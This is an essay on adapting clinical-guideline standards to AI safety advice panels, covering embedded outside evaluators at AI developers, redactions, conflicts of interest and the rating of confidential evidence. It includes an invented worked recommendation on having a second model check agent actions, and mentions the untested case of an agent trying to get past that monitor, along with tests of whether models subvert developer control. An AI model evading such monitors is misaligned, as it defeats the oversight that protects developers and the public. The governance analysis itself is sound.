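In medicine, doctors read the guidelines, while drug companies pay for many of the trials and sell the products. In AI, the same company reads the best-practice document, has run many of the tests that would show whether the advice works, and sells products that following the advice may delay. A medical guideline body can usually find trials of a drug in journals, even if the manufacturer paid for them, but a panel on AI safety may have to ask for evidence from the companies it is advising.

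Most of the Institute of Medicine's rules would need only small changes to account for this. The rules on conflicts of interest and evidence would need larger changes, because they depend on a guideline body being able to find enough experts outside the industry and to publish what its panel read.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In late 2026 two AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. A panel writing best-practice documents would depend on evaluators like these for evidence, and the terms they work under show how much a developer is willing to share.

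Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

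The table compares three of these arrangements. It draws on Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR's assessment at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
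|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may ask to remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
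| What the evaluator may say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depend on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

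A committee of the UK Parliament then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined in a letter of 4 December to supply the full report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR that the evidence supports the conclusion.

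Redaction can also change how a conclusion sounds. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that it had passed that factor. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A standard for AI documents should require the public and confidential versions to state the same conclusion with the same confidence, and should require an outsider who has read both to confirm that they do.

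OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full report to the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety. A panel could also give its full report to such a committee, although one within the company's parent organisation is a poor substitute for an outside reader.

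The right to describe such limits, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", soon proved useful. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo complained in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying the whole assessment now covered "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they will know to check the scope of Apollo's final reports.

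Other researchers had already objected that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no agreed standard exists for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

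### Who would sit on the panel

Standard 3.1, on having methodologists, specialists and people the advice will affect in the group that writes it, applies almost unchanged to AI safety documents. Some of the methodologists could come from medicine. They would need help with the technology, but people who have spent years spotting unfair comparisons between drugs can learn to spot unfair comparisons between safety tests.

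AI safety documents would need a substitute for the rule on patients. A patient who takes a drug bears its side effects, but the people an AI model harms may never have used it. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breaks into a hospital's network, it harms the hospital and its patients, who didn't choose the product. A panel can't represent everyone a model might harm, but it could recruit people with relevant experience, such as security staff from organisations whose systems agents have entered without permission.

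The standard should also set a minimum share of outsiders on the panel and the share of votes a recommendation needs, which the Institute of Medicine didn't do. Two outsiders on a nine-member panel can't block a recommendation that needs seven votes. If outsiders made up at least a third of the panel and every recommendation needed three-quarters of the votes, the outsiders could block a recommendation by voting together.

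### Shares, free access and firm beliefs

Under Standard 2.3, panel members would sell any investment that the recommendations could affect. Many employees of AI developers hold shares or options in their company, and some keep them after they leave, so a disclosure form should cover holdings as well as current employers. Under Anthropic's own test, which is a reasonable start, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A panel advising the whole industry would have to apply this test to every developer, since a shareholder in one company may gain from rules that burden another.

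Access to models is a less familiar interest. On its home page, METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of a model. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. The free tokens probably matter less than the access, because an evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can't do much of its work. Researchers who depend on a company for data or grants are in a similar position.

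Excluding everyone who has had such access would leave few people who know how the newest models behave. The standard should require members to declare what they received and what it was worth, and give members who currently have access only a minority of the votes. Payment for evaluating a company is a stronger reason for exclusion than access is. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, no single developer could punish an evaluator for a critical report, though the industry as a whole still might.

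Some evaluators have products to sell, a financial interest like a surgeon's in an operation. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so its staff would have an interest in any recommendation to monitor models. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Declaration forms for AI panels should cover job offers and takeover talks, though a form for doctors would be unlikely to cover the latter. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

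Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The points about staffing and authority are persuasive, since 2.5 people can't watch a whole company. But the ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. A panel could require members to withdraw if their partner, relative or housemate works at a developer, and only to declare looser friendships.

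Many people in this field also hold strong views on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and some have built careers on warning about it or dismissing the warnings. Excluding them all would empty the panel, so the form should ask about specific work, as in medicine. A member who designed a safety test shouldn't rate the evidence for it, and a member who has campaigned for or against a particular law shouldn't vote on advice that would support it. The guideline body can best handle differences in general outlook by appointing people who disagree and publishing how they voted.

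### Letting developers' staff speak without a vote

The antithrombotic guideline let specialists with conflicts of interest prepare and interpret evidence, while others were supposed to decide. The same division of roles suits AI developers. An engineer doesn't need a vote to tell a panel that a test takes three weeks, or that a recommended safeguard stops working when agents run in parallel.

However, a doctor who gives evidence to a panel usually speaks as an individual. A developer's employee may need the company's permission, as the attestation rule in Apollo's agreement shows, and the company will prefer to send people whose evidence helps it. A panel should therefore choose its own witnesses, publish its requests for information, and record which requests a company refused. It could also question former employees if their confidentiality agreements allow them to answer.

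Developers might reject advice they had no vote on. Most leading developers signed the EU code, which independent chairs wrote, but they had a legal reason to do so. Fewer might accept a document without that incentive.

Excluding conflicted staff, like excluding conflicted doctors, would mainly deprive the panel of the judgments that a conflict distorts most easily, here about whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The staff should leave before the final discussion as well as the vote, because they can still influence a close decision if they stay in the room.

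### Rating evidence that is secret or soon out of date

Standard 4's requirement for a systematic review could apply to AI safety documents too, but a search of journals would miss most of the relevant work. The reviewers would also have to search developers' websites, the reports that accompany new models, and accounts of incidents. They should expect publication bias, since developers can choose which internal tests to publish. The panel could ask every developer for all its tests of a given safeguard, and name those that didn't answer.

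METR has shown that an evaluator can judge a conclusion and its evidence separately. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it also had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

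That differs somewhat from GRADE's distinction between certainty and strength, but it suggests a useful addition. A panel could rate certainty twice, first on the public evidence and then on everything it has seen. The gap between the ratings would show readers how much they were taking on trust. In its updated review of the same report, METR similarly tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence.

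The public rating should normally limit the strength of the recommendation. The drawback is that a panel would sometimes have to give weaker advice than its members thought right. But if secret evidence could justify strong advice, a developer could influence a recommendation by showing the panel favourable results that nobody else could check.

The panel would also need secure ways to handle what it reads. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A few members without financial conflicts could read the most sensitive material and summarise it for the others. The guideline should name these members, since the others would rely partly on their summaries when voting.

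GRADE can be used with uncertain measurements of fast-moving technology. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on one index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A panel asking whether the pace had at least doubled would lower its certainty rating for imprecision, because the interval includes values both below and above 2.

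Stale evidence is a bigger problem, but GRADE's category of indirectness covers it, since a test on last year's model is indirect evidence about this year's. A panel should lower its rating of the evidence when developers no longer use the tested models, unless the result has held across several generations of models. The advice can remain just as strong, because its strength also depends on the possible harm and the cost of preventing it. Rating evidence and advice separately is therefore even more useful in AI safety than in medicine.

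### One recommendation in full

In an invented example, a panel of 12 considers developers whose AI agents can change code on the company's internal systems. It asks whether having a second model check every action before it takes effect (the intervention) lets fewer harmful actions through (the outcome) than having staff spot-check actions afterwards (the comparison). The panel publishes this:

> For AI developers whose agents can change code on internal systems, we suggest that a second model check every action before it takes effect, instead of relying on later spot checks by staff. (Conditional recommendation; low certainty on public evidence, moderate on all evidence.)

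| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Public evidence | Two tests with 400 harmful actions that testers had planted, half assigned at random to each method |
| Benefit | 30 of every 100 harmful actions got through with the second model and 90 with spot checks, a difference of 60 (95% interval 53 to 66) |
| Cost | The second model also stopped 0.5% of harmless actions |
| Confidential evidence | One developer's tests on current models, with similar results; two unconflicted members read them in full |
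| Certainty on public evidence | Low: down two levels for indirectness, because testers planted the actions and the models were old |
| Certainty on all evidence | Moderate: down one level, because the confidential tests covered current models but also used planted actions |
| Votes | Nine for a conditional recommendation, three for a strong one |
| Interests | No voting member holds shares in a developer; two had free access to models; three developers' engineers gave evidence and did not vote |
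| Requests refused | Two developers declined to share their tests |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier for any developer that changes either model |

A developer can calculate how much staff time the advice would require. If its agents take 20,000 harmless actions a day, the second model will stop about 100 of them. One of the engineers told the panel that staff need three minutes to clear each one, so clearing them all would take about five hours a day. A small company might reasonably decline to take on that much work, though it would be a negligible burden for a large one.

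The three dissenters argued that one serious break-in could outweigh the burden of years of checking. GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence when a treatment might save lives in a deadly illness. But if the possibility of a catastrophe were enough, panels could justify strong recommendations for almost any AI safety measure. The majority replied that nobody had tested the second model against an agent trying to get past it, so the benefit might disappear in the cases that mattered most. This reasoning shows readers who disagree which step to dispute and researchers which test to run next.

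Under standard 6.2, only strong recommendations must be worded so that an auditor can check compliance. An AI standard could go slightly further and ask developers to record why they declined a conditional recommendation. An auditor could then tell whether a company had considered the recommendation or had never read the document.

### Comments and expiry dates

The rules on public drafts transfer easily to AI safety documents, but the confidentiality of reviewers in standard 7.2 does not. A developer should comment on rules for its own products under its own name and within the same period as everyone else. If a comment would expose a security weakness, the guideline body could withhold the details but still publish who commented and what the panel changed.

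Outside reviewers already influence the text of AI companies' documents. According to METR, both an earlier Anthropic risk report and METR's review of it went through several revisions during the review process. Such exchanges can correct mistakes before publication, but they also make the reviewer a kind of co-author. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR addressed this by publishing its original and updated reviews together, explaining the differences and recommending that people read the original review. A standard could require the same of anyone who reviews a draft.

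Review dates set in years would be almost useless. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The document should therefore state which models its evidence covers, and each recommendation should lapse when developers replace those models, unless the panel confirms it. This resembles a living guideline but is stricter, since an old clinical recommendation normally stays in force until somebody withdraws it. Panels can't meet after every release, so they would need a small team to sort recommendations into those that plainly still apply and those that need a new vote.

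### Tools for grading the result

Several groups have proposed parts of such a system. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a rubric for grading the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous models. It has seven criteria, including credibility, transparency and external scrutiny, with grades from A to F. They did not measure whether graders would agree. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its pilot at OpenAI.

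These tools cover companies' policies, test reports and evaluators' working conditions. None of them grades best-practice documents the way AGREE II grades clinical guidelines. In 2026, two teams tried AGREE II on fairly similar documents, namely checklists and position statements for people who study or use AI in medicine.

Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, scored 16 documents. The median score was 86.1 percent for clarity but only 35.4 percent for rigour, where the highest score was 54.2 percent. The two reviewers still recommended every document, 12 of them with modifications. Their agreement was 0.78 for rigour but 0.31 for clarity, perhaps partly because the documents' clarity scores were so similar that small disagreements mattered more.

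In *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) used four appraisers to score 27 documents and reported agreement above 0.88 in every domain. Both teams scored iCARE, a checklist for research on AI in interventional radiology, where doctors use imaging to guide procedures.

| Domain | iCARE's score from Ochman and colleagues | iCARE's score from Vinay and colleagues |
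|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 72.2% | 93.1% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 58.3% | 65.3% |
| Rigour of development | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| Clarity of presentation | 86.1% | 25.0% |

One team found iCARE very clear and the other found it very unclear. The teams also differed widely on the rigour of CLEAR, a checklist for extracting data from medical images. One scored it 54.2 percent and the other 99.0 percent, but they give different years for it, so they may have read different papers. The table leaves out the last two domains, applicability and editorial independence, because Vinay and colleagues seem to have scored each as if it had three items, when applicability has four and editorial independence has two.

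High agreement within a team evidently doesn't mean another team would give similar scores. Ochman and colleagues wrote their own guidance on applying AGREE II to such documents, and four appraisers working together can easily develop shared habits. An instrument for AI safety documents would need worked examples for each score, like those in the rehabilitation workbook, and its designers should test it with teams that have never met. It would also need new items on which models the evidence covers, what the panel couldn't publish, and which developers gave its members access.

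### Whether developers would use the advice

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on what makes AI developers follow outside advice. The exchanges with METR are somewhat encouraging. Anthropic revised a risk report during METR's review, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's later conclusions about the pace of its research. But Anthropic had invited these reviews, and agreeing with them didn't require delaying a product.

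Developers may be more willing to use work that helps them build models. OpenAI, in a description Mowshowitz quotes, says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. An evaluator can be useful to a company without being much of a check on it, so whether developers use a safety document would, by itself, be a poor measure of its quality.

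Vinay and colleagues found that medical AI checklists with higher scores for rigour received somewhat more attention online (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation was slightly stronger for clarity and for involving the people affected. However, a checklist can get attention without being used, and a few famous documents may account for much of the pattern. The most discussed checklist, CONSORT-AI, extended one for clinical trials that researchers already knew and many journals supported.

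AI developers can often rerun a safety test on their own models within days, whereas a family doctor can't repeat a drug trial. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Best-practice documents should therefore include the tests they rely on wherever publishing them is safe. A company that doubts the panel could then check the result and publish its own if it differs.

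### Speed, cost and false authority

Developers might replace every model in a conventional guideline's evidence before the guideline came out. METR worked faster, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic and publishing a week later. A panel covering the industry would take longer, because METR was answering a narrow question about one company, but the panel could publish recommendations one at a time. The few good COVID-19 guidelines also show that a panel can work both quickly and carefully.

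Cost is a weaker objection to such standards in AI safety than in medicine. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Either investment would pay for 5,000 clinical guidelines at the 2003 average of $200,000 each. The difficulty is funding a panel without giving the companies control over it. The obvious way would be a pooled fund that gives them no say in appointments or drafts. Small developers would still have to pay to follow the advice, which is a good reason to state that cost in every recommendation.

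A company could also fill in every form and invite evaluators, but show them very little. Publishing the requests it refused would expose some of this, as Apollo's complaint did within weeks, but wouldn't force the company to open its files. An evaluator that complains too often may also not be invited back. Only a regulator, or a certifier whose approval companies need, could impose a real penalty.

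The objection about false authority is the hardest to answer. Panels, votes and ratings could make guesses look like established science, and a regulator might copy a conditional recommendation into law without its rating. The rating is harder to drop if the panel puts it inside the recommendation, as clinical panels do. But most AI safety advice would probably start with low certainty, and a developer could cite the low rating as a reason to do nothing. The panel's best defence is to state beside the rating what could go wrong if the developer waits for better evidence.
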